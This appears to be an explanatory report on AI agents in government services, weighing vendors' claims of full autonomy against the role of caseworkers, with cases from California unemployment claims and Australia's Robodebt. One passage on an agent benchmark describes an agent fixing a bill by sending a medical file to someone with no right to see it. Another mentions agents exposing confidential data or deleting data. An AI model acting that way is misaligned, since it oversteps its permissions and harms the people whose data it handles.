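# Vendor claims of full autonomy and the role of human staff in automated government services

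## How a government case is decided and what can be automated

In automated government services, software takes some or all of the steps that an official would otherwise take in a person's case, such as a claim for unemployment benefit or a tax return. Governments have used computers for parts of this work for decades. More recently, companies have begun to offer agencies systems based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some of these companies say their product can run a process from start to finish. In such a fully autonomous workflow, software takes every step from intake to final action, and no person acts on the individual case. An agency considering such an offer has to work out which steps can run unattended and which still need a caseworker, the public employee who handles individual cases and knows how the process works in practice.

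The software comes in several kinds. A rule engine applies fixed, programmed rules to case data. A predictive model learns patterns from past cases and gives each new case a score. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. An AI agent is built on a language model, carries out several steps by itself and can act in other computer systems, for example by querying a wage database and then sending a letter. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five classes, because the class affects whether anyone can inspect a decision, contest it or be held accountable for it. An official can print the rule that a rule engine applied. A language model can write a fluent explanation of its output, but the explanation may not match how it produced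 that output.

### One claim from intake to appeal

California's handling of unemployment claims is documented in unusual detail. In July 2020, as pandemic claims overwhelmed the Employment Development Department, the state agency that pays unemployment benefit, the governor sent in a team to find out why. *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020) reports the team's findings from six weeks of interviews, system checks and watching staff at work. In one August week the department received about 60,400 electronic claims a day. Roughly 60% were processed automatically, and the other 24,000 or so a day went to staff, who had never finished more than 2,400 in a day.

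Suppose a cook in Fresno loses her job and files a claim online. A rule engine can reject a form with a blank field or stop her from opening a second claim. California lacked a check for second claims, and 272,103 people filed more than once between late April and the start of August, probably because they had heard nothing back. Staff had to merge the duplicates by hand. A predictive model can identify claims that are likely to be complicated and route them to experienced staff. An AI agent can talk her through the questions. It can also fill in the form from existing records for a caseworker to confirm, as ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* describes. She may also use an agent of her own. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 possible cases, from 11 jurisdictions,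 in which AI tools may have contributed to a surge in submissions to government.

The department then has to establish who she is. A rule engine compares her name, date of birth and Social Security number with federal records. A predictive model can estimate the chance that she is an impostor, and an agent can ask for a missing document and read the photo of it that she sends. Identity checks were the bottleneck in California, where they accounted for 78% of the claims that went to staff.

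The evidence in the cook's case covers her past wages and why she left her job. Rule engines can process only data in fixed fields, so proof of wages from another state often had to be mailed on paper and handled by a person. A predictive model can flag unusual wage figures. Language models probably change this step most, since they can read a payslip or an employer's letter. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that half of 70 government functions were rated ready for agents under a World Economic Forum framework, led by document validation, appointments and public information, none of which determines whether the cook gets paid.

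A rule engine should do the calculation. California subtracts $25 or 25% from a claimant's weekly earnings and pays nothing if the remainder exceeds her weekly benefit, a calculation with one right answer. A predictive model is no use here, and a language model can do harm. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which eight language models received the same legislation and applicant data as a formal rule engine. The models failed on chains of exceptions, where one exemption depends on another. Newer models may do better, and the test favored the rule engine because someone had already translated the law into correct rules for it. Errors in that translation have often caused failures in American benefit systems, and Rystrøm and colleagues cite the eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples.

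An unemployment claim is simple to decide when the facts are undisputed. A cook who earned enough and was laid off gets paid. The decision is harder if her employer writes that she quit. A rule engine can only pass that conflict to a person. A predictive model can estimate how often claims like hers fail, but that doesn't establish why she left. An AI agent can read both accounts, compare them with the law and draft a reasoned decision. Whether the agency may issue that draft without an official's approval depends on the country and the programme.

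The next step is to send the notice. Rule engines fill in templates, so one mistake can affect many notices. California's system hid a claimant's wages until staff had confirmed her identity, but it still sent the standard award letter, with the amount shown as $0. These letters led to frantic calls. A predictive model could identify the people least likely to answer a letter. An agent could have explained to the cook that the zero was a placeholder, but only if someone had given it that information.

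A rule engine releases the payment, and a predictive model can hold back a transfer that resembles earlier fraud. An agent can trace a lost debit card if it has access to the bank's systems, which it may well not have. In August 2020 the department had 352,236 queued messages about debit cards, and only Bank of America could answer them.

If she appeals, a rule engine can check the deadline, a predictive model can sort the appeals and an agent can assemble the file. But an appeal is meant to have somebody other than the first decider look at the case again, and rerunning the same software is likely to repeat the first run's mistake. Volume is also becoming a problem. Schmitz and colleagues note that some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

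### Where the person stands

Vendors and agencies often answer worries about automation with the phrase "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to several fields that use it differently. In aviation the human must prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human must authorise an action, and in machine learning the human supplies corrections that improve the model. A contract that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these.

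*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a clearer test based on whether a decision would be issued if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If it would, but the person can still step in, they are on the loop. A common third position is over the loop, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) defines as a person setting the aims and reviewing the totals.

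Take the cook's claim at the moment when the software has produced a refusal, on the ground that she walked out.

- With a human in the loop, a caseworker must approve or make the decision before it takes effect. She opens the file, sees that the employer's letter names a different restaurant, and overrides the system, which means that she makes a decision that departs from its output.
- With a human on the loop, the refusal goes out at midnight unless a supervisor who is watching the queue stops it. The supervisor may have thousands of others on the same screen.
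- With a human over the loop, a manager has set targets, such as the federal ones of making 87% of first payments within 21 days and keeping improper payments under 10%. The cook's refusal reaches that manager as one unit in a monthly count.
- With no human at all, the refusal goes out and nobody looks at it. If she appeals, the appeal officer may be the first person to read the employer's letter.

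Timing matters as much as position. A supervisor who checks a batch of refusals before the letters go out can still reverse the cook's, while one who audits the letters a week later can only improve future decisions. Baum and Laux class both checks as reactive control, differing only in how late they come. They treat limits that people set before the system runs as a different kind of control. For example, an agency might allow an agent to approve claims but never to refuse them.

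Human oversight can fail differently in each position. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that under heavy volume, approval turns into rubber-stamping, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People who only monitor lose attention, and people who only read totals learn late about harm to individuals. Darapaneni and colleagues advise mixing the positions according to what is at stake. Most agencies already mix them from step to step and claim to claim, so a statement that a service "has human oversight" means little unless it names the step. In July 2026, for example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace its claims processors. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) also relayed a complaint from Representative Nikki Budzinski that some employees see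 the new claims tools produce incorrect information. Those employees are in a position to notice errors but may not have the time and authority to correct them.

### Exceptions and what caseworkers know

An exception is a case that does not fit the pattern the process was built for. In California, exceptions often arose from the system itself rather than from anything unusual about the person. Addresses that were too long for the database had created 7,695 tasks for staff by the end of August 2020, and recently discharged soldiers had to file their claims on paper.

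Experienced staff knew which data to distrust. The scanner in the identity office could not pick up red, and Californian driving licences print the date of birth and licence number in red, so clerks copied those details onto the page by hand before scanning. The strike team saw one clerk swap a 1 and a 7. Experienced staff also knew that they could safely ignore 730,023 open tasks titled "Stop Payment Alert - Claim Review", which were leftover system notices. A new employee, or an agent working from the titles, might well have treated each one as a reason to stop someone's payments.

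Staff also knew which questions claimants misread. The fortnightly form asked whether there was any reason, other than sickness or injury, that the claimant could not have accepted full-time work. Many healthy people thought the honest answer during a pandemic was yes, but that answer could lose them the week's benefit. On the form for the special pandemic programme, the department had to refuse anyone who ticked "none of these apply" in the list of reasons for being out of work. A rule engine would process both answers normally, even if the claimant had misread the question.

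Staff who could not handle a task in their own queue walked over to a colleague who could, or passed it along in large spreadsheets that circulated among office managers. These workarounds, which Richardson and Pahlka call "off the books", kept claims moving, but they also hid the problem from the division that assigned the queues, which went on believing that its scheme worked.

A vendor who asks for the process documentation will find little of this in it, partly because manuals are general on purpose. *We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) cites a classic study of photocopier instructions, which made practical sense only to someone standing at the machine. California's claims staff had an 800-page training manual and still needed six months to learn the job. Job descriptions also leave out parts of the work. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints,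 and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) compared them with caseworkers' own notes. The descriptions listed court paperwork, while the notes also showed caseworkers going to court with parents to help them through the hearing.

Staff deliberately leave some knowledge unrecorded. In the Danish job centre that Petersen and colleagues studied, the law offered two categories: people ready to work and people who first needed other measures. Caseworkers privately split the second group into "light" and "heavy", according to how realistic a job seemed, and managed their cases accordingly. They refused to record the split because it rested on shifting judgements of a person's character, which they thought it wrong to put on file. A model trained on the files therefore learns from records that lack a category the staff relied on. Even recorded data can mislead a developer who does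 not know how it was produced. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services (2025)* makes this point about homelessness databases, whose entries rest on frontline workers' interpretation of uncertain facts.

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) describes public-sector tasks as ideal for automation because they are well documented, consistent in structure and highly repetitive. That seems about right for California's automatic 60%. The paper, which draws on interviews with six German officials, also acknowledges that many processes are still partly manual and spread across old systems, and it recommends that agencies design their tests of agents with operational staff. Software can also pass on expertise that has been written down. Nava Labs reports that a chatbot that answers policy questions with citations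 raised decision accuracy by about 40% among 125 caseworkers, with larger gains for the less experienced. This is a developer's figure from a pilot, but an improvement is plausible.

Caseworkers' knowledge can also be unreliable or hard to challenge. The Danish claimant whom staff privately rated "heavy" could not dispute a label she had never seen. In California, the strike team listened to four live calls in one office, and staff turned two of the callers away as suspected fraudsters. Department staff were also sure that the tens of thousands of people who never answered an identity letter were criminals, yet there was unopened mail in every office the team visited. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) advises keeping people involved wherever a task depends on uncodified knowledge. This advice is sound, but somebody should also check that knowledge.

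### Two kinds of error

A system that screens claims for fraud can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful flag marks a case as suspect or ineligible when it is neither. A missed error is an incorrect case that the system, or the person reviewing it, lets through. Vendors often quote a single accuracy figure, which doesn't show how the two trade off or how much depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are fraudulent.

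Suppose 100,000 people file claims and 2% of them are committing fraud. A tool correctly classifies 95% of the fraudsters and 95% of everyone else.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 4,900 | 6,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 93,100 | 93,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,800 people with a flag, 1,900 are guilty, or about 28%. The tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but the honest group is 49 times larger, so its 5% outnumbers the other group's 95%. As a formula, with base rate *p*, share of frauds caught *s* and share of honest people wrongly flagged *f*:

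share of flags that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049) ≈ 0.28

If only half a percent of claimants are fraudulent, about 9% of the same tool's flags are correct. An agency can raise the threshold to flag fewer honest people, which means missing more fraud, or it can have staff read every flag. An experienced claims processor in California got through 24 claims a day, so 6,800 flags would take one person 283 working days.

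California's real numbers were worse than the textbook's. Between May and July 2020 the department's identity database held 183,167 cases, and reviewers judged 804 of the people in them, or 0.44%, to be impostors. The checks delayed an enormous number of honest claimants and caught few impostors. Even 804 may be too many, since the state appeals board overturned 53% of the identity decisions it heard in the first half of the year. That rate does not apply directly to everyone else, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case. The checks also missed fraud, since a thief with a stolen Social Security number could easily pass through the automatic route, as had happened in the frauds then in the newspapers.

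### Why a benefit office is not a bank

Banks also run fraud filters that annoy honest customers, but those customers can change banks. The cook cannot take her Californian claim to another department, however badly this one treats her. In July 2020 about 600,000 different people were calling the only phone line whose staff could change a claim, and the strike team estimated that at most one caller in a thousand got through on a given day. A company with that record would lose its customers and learn from the loss, but the department only received more calls.

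Administrative law in most democracies also requires officials to explain a consequential decision to the person it affects, so that she can contest it. The cook can dispute "Your employer states that you resigned on 3 June", but a risk score of 0.87 gives her no specific claim to dispute. An agent's well-written paragraph helps her only if it states the actual ground of the refusal.

A faulty rule in software can also harm more people than a caseworker who misreads a rule, because the software applies it to every case as soon as it goes live. One of California's identity checks sent a claim to staff if the applicant gave a middle initial and the Social Security record showed no middle name, or vice versa. The strike team advised the department to switch off this check and others like it until it had a better system. Managers hesitated because they feared fraud, and hundreds of thousands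 more claims went into the manual queue during the surge at the end of August.

Automating more claims can also help claimants. The strike team's main remedy for the backlog was more automation through an outside identity service, ID.me. The team expected the service to raise the share of claims that needed no staff from about 60% to 91%, which would free experienced processors to handle the rest.

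## What vendors promise and how agencies have answered

Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), are among the main sellers of AI agents to government. All five promise some form of autonomy but also publish statements that qualify the promise, sometimes on the same page.

### The promises and the small print

SAP sells accounting and personnel software that many large organisations use. At its conference in May 2026, chief executive Christian Klein presented the "Autonomous Enterprise", in which "agents run the business", and described applications that "reason, decide, and act for you" (SAP, 2026). In the same speech, he said that 80% accuracy was not good enough for critical business and that just plugging agents into existing systems would produce no value. SAP defines the term more narrowly for public officials. Its *What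 is the autonomous enterprise* describes agents coordinating routine work while people stay accountable for every decision that needs judgement or due process, and states that "The goal isn't a fully automated government." A benefit office could meet that definition and still have an official decide every disputed claim.

ServiceNow, whose software handles IT tickets and other internal requests, announced an "Autonomous Workforce" for US government customers in March 2026 (ServiceNow, 2026). It consists of AI "specialists" that carry out high-volume, repeatable tasks from start to finish. The first was a help desk agent that resets passwords, arranges access to software and troubleshoots networks, and can pass requests to human staff. Two months later the company added specialists for finance, legal and other departments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *ServiceNow just unveiled an AI workforce that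 can run your entire company*, wrote that the specialists complete entire processes "without human intervention". KMWorld's *ServiceNow streamlines Autonomous Workforce to every business function*, citing the company, says they complete the same processes "alongside humans". Fortune, which published Lichtenberg's article, discloses that ServiceNow is a partner.

Salesforce, best known for customer records, offers a "limitless digital workforce" and puts the US federal government's potential productivity gains at up to $1 trillion. Nasi Jazayeri, who runs its public sector business, called agentic AI "essentially a digital twin of a human role" in an interview that Salesforce (2025) wrote up, but said it was "not about replacing people". Jazayeri's colleague Paul Tatum described a typical customer who clears ten cases a day while twenty more arrive. An agent would process the backlog overnight,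 and in the morning the employee would confirm that 90% of the cases were fine. The employee would nominally be a human in the loop, but would be approving in one morning what used to take two days or more, and so would have to read much faster or skip some of the reading.

*Agentic AI in action*, a unit in Microsoft's training material for public servants, promises "millions of transactions annually without adding staff". The same unit has people reviewing decisions at key checkpoints, and in its benefits example the agent sorts applications, flags incomplete ones and recommends where to send them. In another unit, Microsoft describes software that remembers where a case stood, so staff need not restart it after a pause. Microsoft says benefit and permit workflows can therefore continue "without requiring human prompting at each stage", a phrase that makes a modest feature sound like full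 autonomy.

AWS's public statements probably differ from each other more than any other vendor's. New Statesman's *Agentic AI will power governments of the future* (2025), an advertorial made with AWS, calls agents "capable of autonomously delivering on core government missions". On AWS's technical blog, two of its specialists write that for decisions on benefits this kind of pitch "skips a few chapters". AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states: "Most production deployments don't start fully autonomous, and many won't." It recommends widening an agent's authority in stages, as measured accuracy allows. Ministers are more likely to read the advertorial than the blog, which is more likely to reach the engineers who have to build the system.

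### How such claims can mislead

Vendors don't agree on what "autonomous" means. ServiceNow applies it to a password reset and SAP to coordinating routine work, and neither is a fully autonomous workflow for something like an unemployment claim. A buyer learns more by asking which of the agent's actions take effect before anyone reviews them.

Demonstrations tend to use clean cases. Tatum tried Salesforce's Agentforce on a complicated avocado import and was impressed when it caught a wrong reference number and a missing certificate of origin. But that was one case, chosen by the seller, and it gives no error rate. Even careful researchers often start from tidy records. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business workflows with eligibility rules and approvals, reviewers check each test case for whether every identifier resolves and whether the records in different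 systems agree before the agent starts. This check is reasonable because a test needs a right answer, but California's claims staff spent much of the summer of 2020 working on records that did not agree.

In FedScoop's *AI agents are ready to act. Is government ready to let them?*, Mike Hurt, the head of ServiceNow's US public sector business, advises agencies to test agents on incomplete records and conflicting instructions, and to have the employees who handle exceptions help design the tests. An agency could reasonably apply that advice to any vendor, including ServiceNow.

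Surveys that the sellers pay for are another common support. MeriTalk quotes Tatum on research by the analyst firm IDC, which Salesforce sponsored, in which 85% of government leaders believed that AI was significantly improving productivity. Belief is a weak measure when the agency could have counted finished cases. Salesforce also reports that 87% of Americans would use an agent to navigate public services, but someone who would like help with a form may not want software to refuse their claim. Sponsored surveys can also produce less convenient results. ServiceNow asked 285 IT executives in 19 countries about agents, and more than nine in ten were piloting or introducing them, while only 5% had redesigned jobs, workflows and controls for autonomous operation. (ServiceNow sells help with the redesign as well.)

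A high percentage can also describe a small saving. Raleigh, North Carolina, reports a 98% "deflection rate" for its internal chatbot. Like a resolution rate, that figure depends on what counts as settled. The city also says that ServiceNow's agents have saved it "the equivalent of a full month of time". If that means one employee's month, the saving is about a twelfth of one employee's annual work, in a city of nearly 500,000 people.

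Savings from automation often become visible before its costs. Tatum compares the $5 to $6 that an average call to a government call centre costs with about 26 cents for an exchange with "Bobbi", an agent at Thames Valley Police in England. The two figures come from different services in different countries, and they don't show how many people still need to phone after using the agent. Suppose 100 people use such an agent and 30 then phone because they did not get what they needed. The agent costs $26 and the 30 calls, at $5.50 each, cost $165, which makes $1.91 per person. That is still far cheaper than 100 phone calls, but it is about seven times the advertised price, and it excludes the cost of setting up the software and of staff who check its answers. Hurt makes the same point about time, arguing that agencies should subtract the hours employees spend reviewing an agent's cases from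 the hours it saves.

### Agent washing and the Federal Trade Commission

Some vendors relabel older products, such as chatbots and scripted automation, as AI agents, though these products have little ability to plan or act by themselves. This is called "agent washing". In June 2025 Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on technology purchases, estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors in the field were selling real agents. By November it was calling the practice "commonplace", according to IT Brew's *How to shop for software in the era of agent washing* (2025). The estimate of 130 is now old, and agents have improved a great deal since, but Gartner (2026) repeated the warning in May 2026 to buyers of supply chain software. According to MH&L, a logistics magazine, Gartner's standard there was that software must generate plans, choose the best one and carry it out without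 human intervention. Most products fell short, and Gartner said vendors who promised that much before 2027 were overstating what was possible. Gartner earns money from worried buyers, but its three-part standard is useful because a buyer can check each part.

In the United States, false claims about AI can also break the law. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sued Air AI, which sold business coaching and a telephone agent that it said could replace human customer service staff. FTC (2025) alleged that some buyers, many of them small business owners, lost as much as $250,000. Air AI had advertised an agent that could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications", according to the complaint quoted in DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025). The FTC said the product often could not place a call or take down an email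 address, and buyers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. DLA Piper, a law firm, thought this might be the first consumer protection case about the marketing of agentic AI, or about claims that AI could replace employees.

The company later settled with the FTC, which announced a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment. The judgment was largely suspended because the defendants could not pay, leaving $50,000 for consumer relief, so a buyer who lost $250,000 will not recover much.

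Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" at the FTC, which has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about it. DLA Piper (2026) concludes from the FTC's May 2026 action against CMG, a seller of advertising services, that this protection extends to business customers. A government department that buys an agent whose abilities were overstated would probably have to rely on its contract rather than on the FTC, which is a reason to write the claimed level of autonomy into the contract in measurable terms.

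### The case for taking people out

The most direct argument for removing people has come from officials, who have less to gain from it than vendors do. Ankur Saini is chief product and technology officer for several units of the US Department of Transportation. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, he says he sees no option but for the human to get out of the loop: "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor." One of his units regulates trucking companies. It handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and it suspects that many fraudulent carriers never come up for inspection.

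The arithmetic supports Saini. Half a million inspections is one for every 14 drivers. If an agent requested documents for each inspection and an employee spent ten minutes approving each request, the approvals would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 46 people. If the agent instead wrote to all 7 million drivers, the approvals would be a year's work for about 650 people. A person can keep up with an agent that does existing work faster, but if the agent is meant to check what nobody checks now, requiring a person to approve every step cancels most of the benefit.

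The argument also applies to benefits. For many applicants, the alternative to automation is a queue like California's in 2020, when staff received about ten times as many claims a day as they had ever finished in one day. Critics tend to compare the software with a careful caseworker who has the file open instead. A person who waits three months for a correct decision is harmed by the delay, but error rates don't measure that harm. AWS notes that families lose coverage when an agency misses the deadline for reviewing their case, and that in some states more than 30% of caseworkers leave each year. People who work shifts or look after small children can also reach an automated agent at midnight. Human review adds little protection when overloaded reviewers approve cases without checking them.

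Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that staff and contract cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* reports his view that the tools should do the work "and then report back to us", which would put people on the loop rather than in it.

Both officials attach conditions. Saini would hand over only "benign" decisions, because the government has to be able to explain its decisions. Rojas wants agents to have minimal privileges and would let them run alone only under a strong risk management framework, with continuous network monitoring. He works in IT security and was talking about tools on networks, so his remarks are weak support for letting software deny someone food stamps. Few agencies meet his conditions. PYMNTS reports that more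 than half of US federal agencies are planning agent pilots, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework, and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching an agent off.

### Officials who say people will stay

Other officials at the same events disagreed. Melody Bell, an acting director at the Department of Energy, said her department would "never take the human being out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert, a deputy IT director at the agency that runs Medicare, said the agency's work was too complex for AI to replace people. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, compared using AI to giving a child a gun, in that the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

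None of the three offered evidence, and "never" is a strong claim. Bell's own department already uses AI in place of a large development team to speed up its emergency reporting, and the technology chief of its nuclear security arm expects AI to lead to job cuts. The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to, because Swygert was talking about whole jobs and Saini about single tasks, and many tasks can be automated without eliminating the job. It is harder to settle who decides that a task is benign. A request for documents looks harmless to the agency, but it can end in a refusal if a driver or claimant misses the letter.

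After deep staff cuts in 2025 at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, the Treasury secretary told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for part of the loss. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, with 61% still in development. Over the same period the agency lost many of the people who worked on AI, including 63 full-time or part-time AI workers in its research and analytics unit. IRS officials planned to use more AI but had not worked out which skills they needed or how to replace those they had lost.

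FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reports the audit's finding that half of the chief technology officer's AI team had left by May 2025. The officer paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 projects. The procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff, even though about 80% of the agency's uses of AI involved contractors. One official told GAO that the IRS could shelve a model that picks tax returns for audit, because there might be nobody left to do the audits. Fewer audits would also mean less data for training the next model.

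This bears on Rojas's argument because cuts that make human review unaffordable can also remove the people who would have bought, tested and monitored the software meant to replace it. GAO warned of this risk but did not report that AI had already harmed taxpayers. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, but it was in a poor position to judge a vendor's claims. More than a quarter of the entries in its AI inventory did not state how the tool was supposed to benefit the agency, so there was no stated goal against which to measure those tools' results.

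### How capable agents are in late 2026

AI agents have become much better at office work, so scores from 2025 don't show what an agency can buy now. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. According to OpenAI, it needed about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra scores lower on professional work. Vellum, which sells tools for building agents, lists 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench. On another demanding test, Agents' Last Exam, Astra scored 59.3%. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged this to be below "fire and forget" level but already very useful under an experienced lawyer's supervision.

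OpenAI also found that unintended outcomes occurred 89% less often with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult business scenarios, such as ones where an agent might expose confidential information or delete data. That figure is relative, and a benefits agency would need the absolute rate. If GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in half of these scenarios, Astra would still go wrong in about one in eighteen.

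None of these tests consists of government casework. Rystrøm and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no existing evaluation accurately measured what agents can do in administrative tasks, and that agents' abilities are "jagged", so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the next. The closest approach so far may be *BABA-Bench* (October 2026), which puts agents into 47 simulated worlds built from real cases of patients who needed someone to pursue a matter for them. The agent has to find out whom to contact, deal with delays and obstacles, and stay within its permissions. Grading only the final outcome made agents look more reliable than they were. For instance, an agent could get a bill corrected after sending a medical file to somebody who had no right to see it, and a test that graded only the bill would count that as a success.

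### Ten steps at 98%

A vendor may quote an accuracy for each step of a process, and the figure for the whole process is lower. Take a claim that passes through ten steps, and suppose that the software gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent and nothing catches them, the share of claims that come through with no error at all is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times:

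share of cases with at least one error = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.817 = 0.183

About 18% of claims would contain an error, or about 11,000 a day at California's August 2020 volume of 60,400 claims a day. To reduce that share to 1%, the software would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

The result depends on the assumptions, which often fail.

| What is assumed about the ten steps | Cases left with an error |
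|---|---|
| Errors are independent and nothing catches them | 18.3% |
| All the errors fall on the same cases | 2% |
| No case ever has more than one error | 20% |
| Five steps never fail, the other five are 98% accurate | 9.6% |
| Errors are independent, and a later check catches and corrects three-quarters of the faulty cases | 4.6% |

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. They tend to cluster in unusual cases, such as a claimant with two employers and an address too long for the database. Clustering lowers the share of claims with an error, but the same sort of person repeatedly gets the bad decision. One error can also cause others, as when a misread payslip leads to a wrong calculation and then a wrong letter. The later errors do not add to the 18%, because the claim was already faulty, but they make the fault more serious and harder to trace.

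Steps also differ in how often they produce errors. A rule engine with correct rules will do the benefit calculation almost perfectly, so most errors will come from reading documents and judging conflicting accounts. A validation rule, a caseworker or the claimant who opens the letter will usually catch some of these. Agents can also check their own work, though a model that misread a document once may well misread it the same way again. Some errors, such as a misspelt street name in an otherwise correct file, do no harm.

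The formula applies only to accuracy per step. A benchmark score for whole tasks, like Astra's 72.6%, already includes the compounding. If each task had ten equal and independent steps, that score would correspond to about 96.8% accuracy on each step.

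## Debt and fraud notices sent without an officer's check in Australia and Michigan

Governments took staff out of consequential decisions well before anyone sold them AI agents. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt sent hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients notices that they owed the government money. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide that claimants had committed fraud. Both systems were rule engines, much simpler than language models. Many of the false debts and accusations came from the same calculation, which spread a person's wages evenly over a period, including weeks when they had not worked.

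### What Australian compliance officers used to do

Australian income support depends on a recipient's earnings each fortnight, so recipients declared their earnings fortnightly. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had compared the two records for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to look at the file. Each year it picked the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments. A compliance officer read each file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to give details of the payments. The department could raise a debt only after these checks. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, described this practice in the overview of its report, which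 Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted.

The government expected a package in its 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by pursuing far more of these mismatches. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, more than 14 times as many as officers had been reviewing. The savings depended on handling nearly all of them online with as little staff time as possible.

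Under the new process, the system compared the records and generated a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient did not answer, could not explain it, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and used the result to calculate a debt. It could add a 10% penalty. The department could then deduct the debt from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or use debt collectors.

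Officers no longer checked the file for existing evidence or asked the employer for dates. Recipients had to supply the proof themselves, for work done as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some of the employers had gone out of business. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would use the website, and the department told its compliance officers to send callers to the website too.

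In May and June 2015, Human Services tried the process on 2,600 recipients, with staff doing by hand what the online system would do later. About 60% never responded, far more than the budget estimate had assumed (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). The commission called this result alarming because it meant that about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). Across 866,857 reviews, that would be about 520,000 debts. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department but did not send it.

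The online system went into full operation in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files officers had reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had gone through the system, had debts based on averaging.

### The income-averaging error

Suppose a worker earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly declaring no income each time. Her employer reports the correct total of A$13,000 to the tax office but gives the period as the full financial year. The system divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight. Under a simplified rule, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

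| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Whether she drew benefits | No | Yes |
| Income after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$175 |

false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (500 − 150) = 13 × 175 = A$2,275

With the 10% penalty, the department would ask her for A$2,502.50. This debt arises only because the system lacks the dates she worked, not because anyone lied or miscalculated. With those dates, it would have spread the A$13,000 over 13 fortnights in which she drew no benefits, and there would have been no debt. One payslip or one call to the employer could have supplied the dates.

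Averaging creates a false debt for the honest worker, but it can also undercharge people who do owe money. Suppose someone with the same wages drew benefits in all 26 fortnights and declared no earnings. If the benefit is at least as large as the reduction, the correct debt is 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150), or A$5,525. Averaging produces 26 × 175, or A$4,550, which is A$975 too low, because it applies the A$150 allowance to 26 fortnights of earnings instead of 13.

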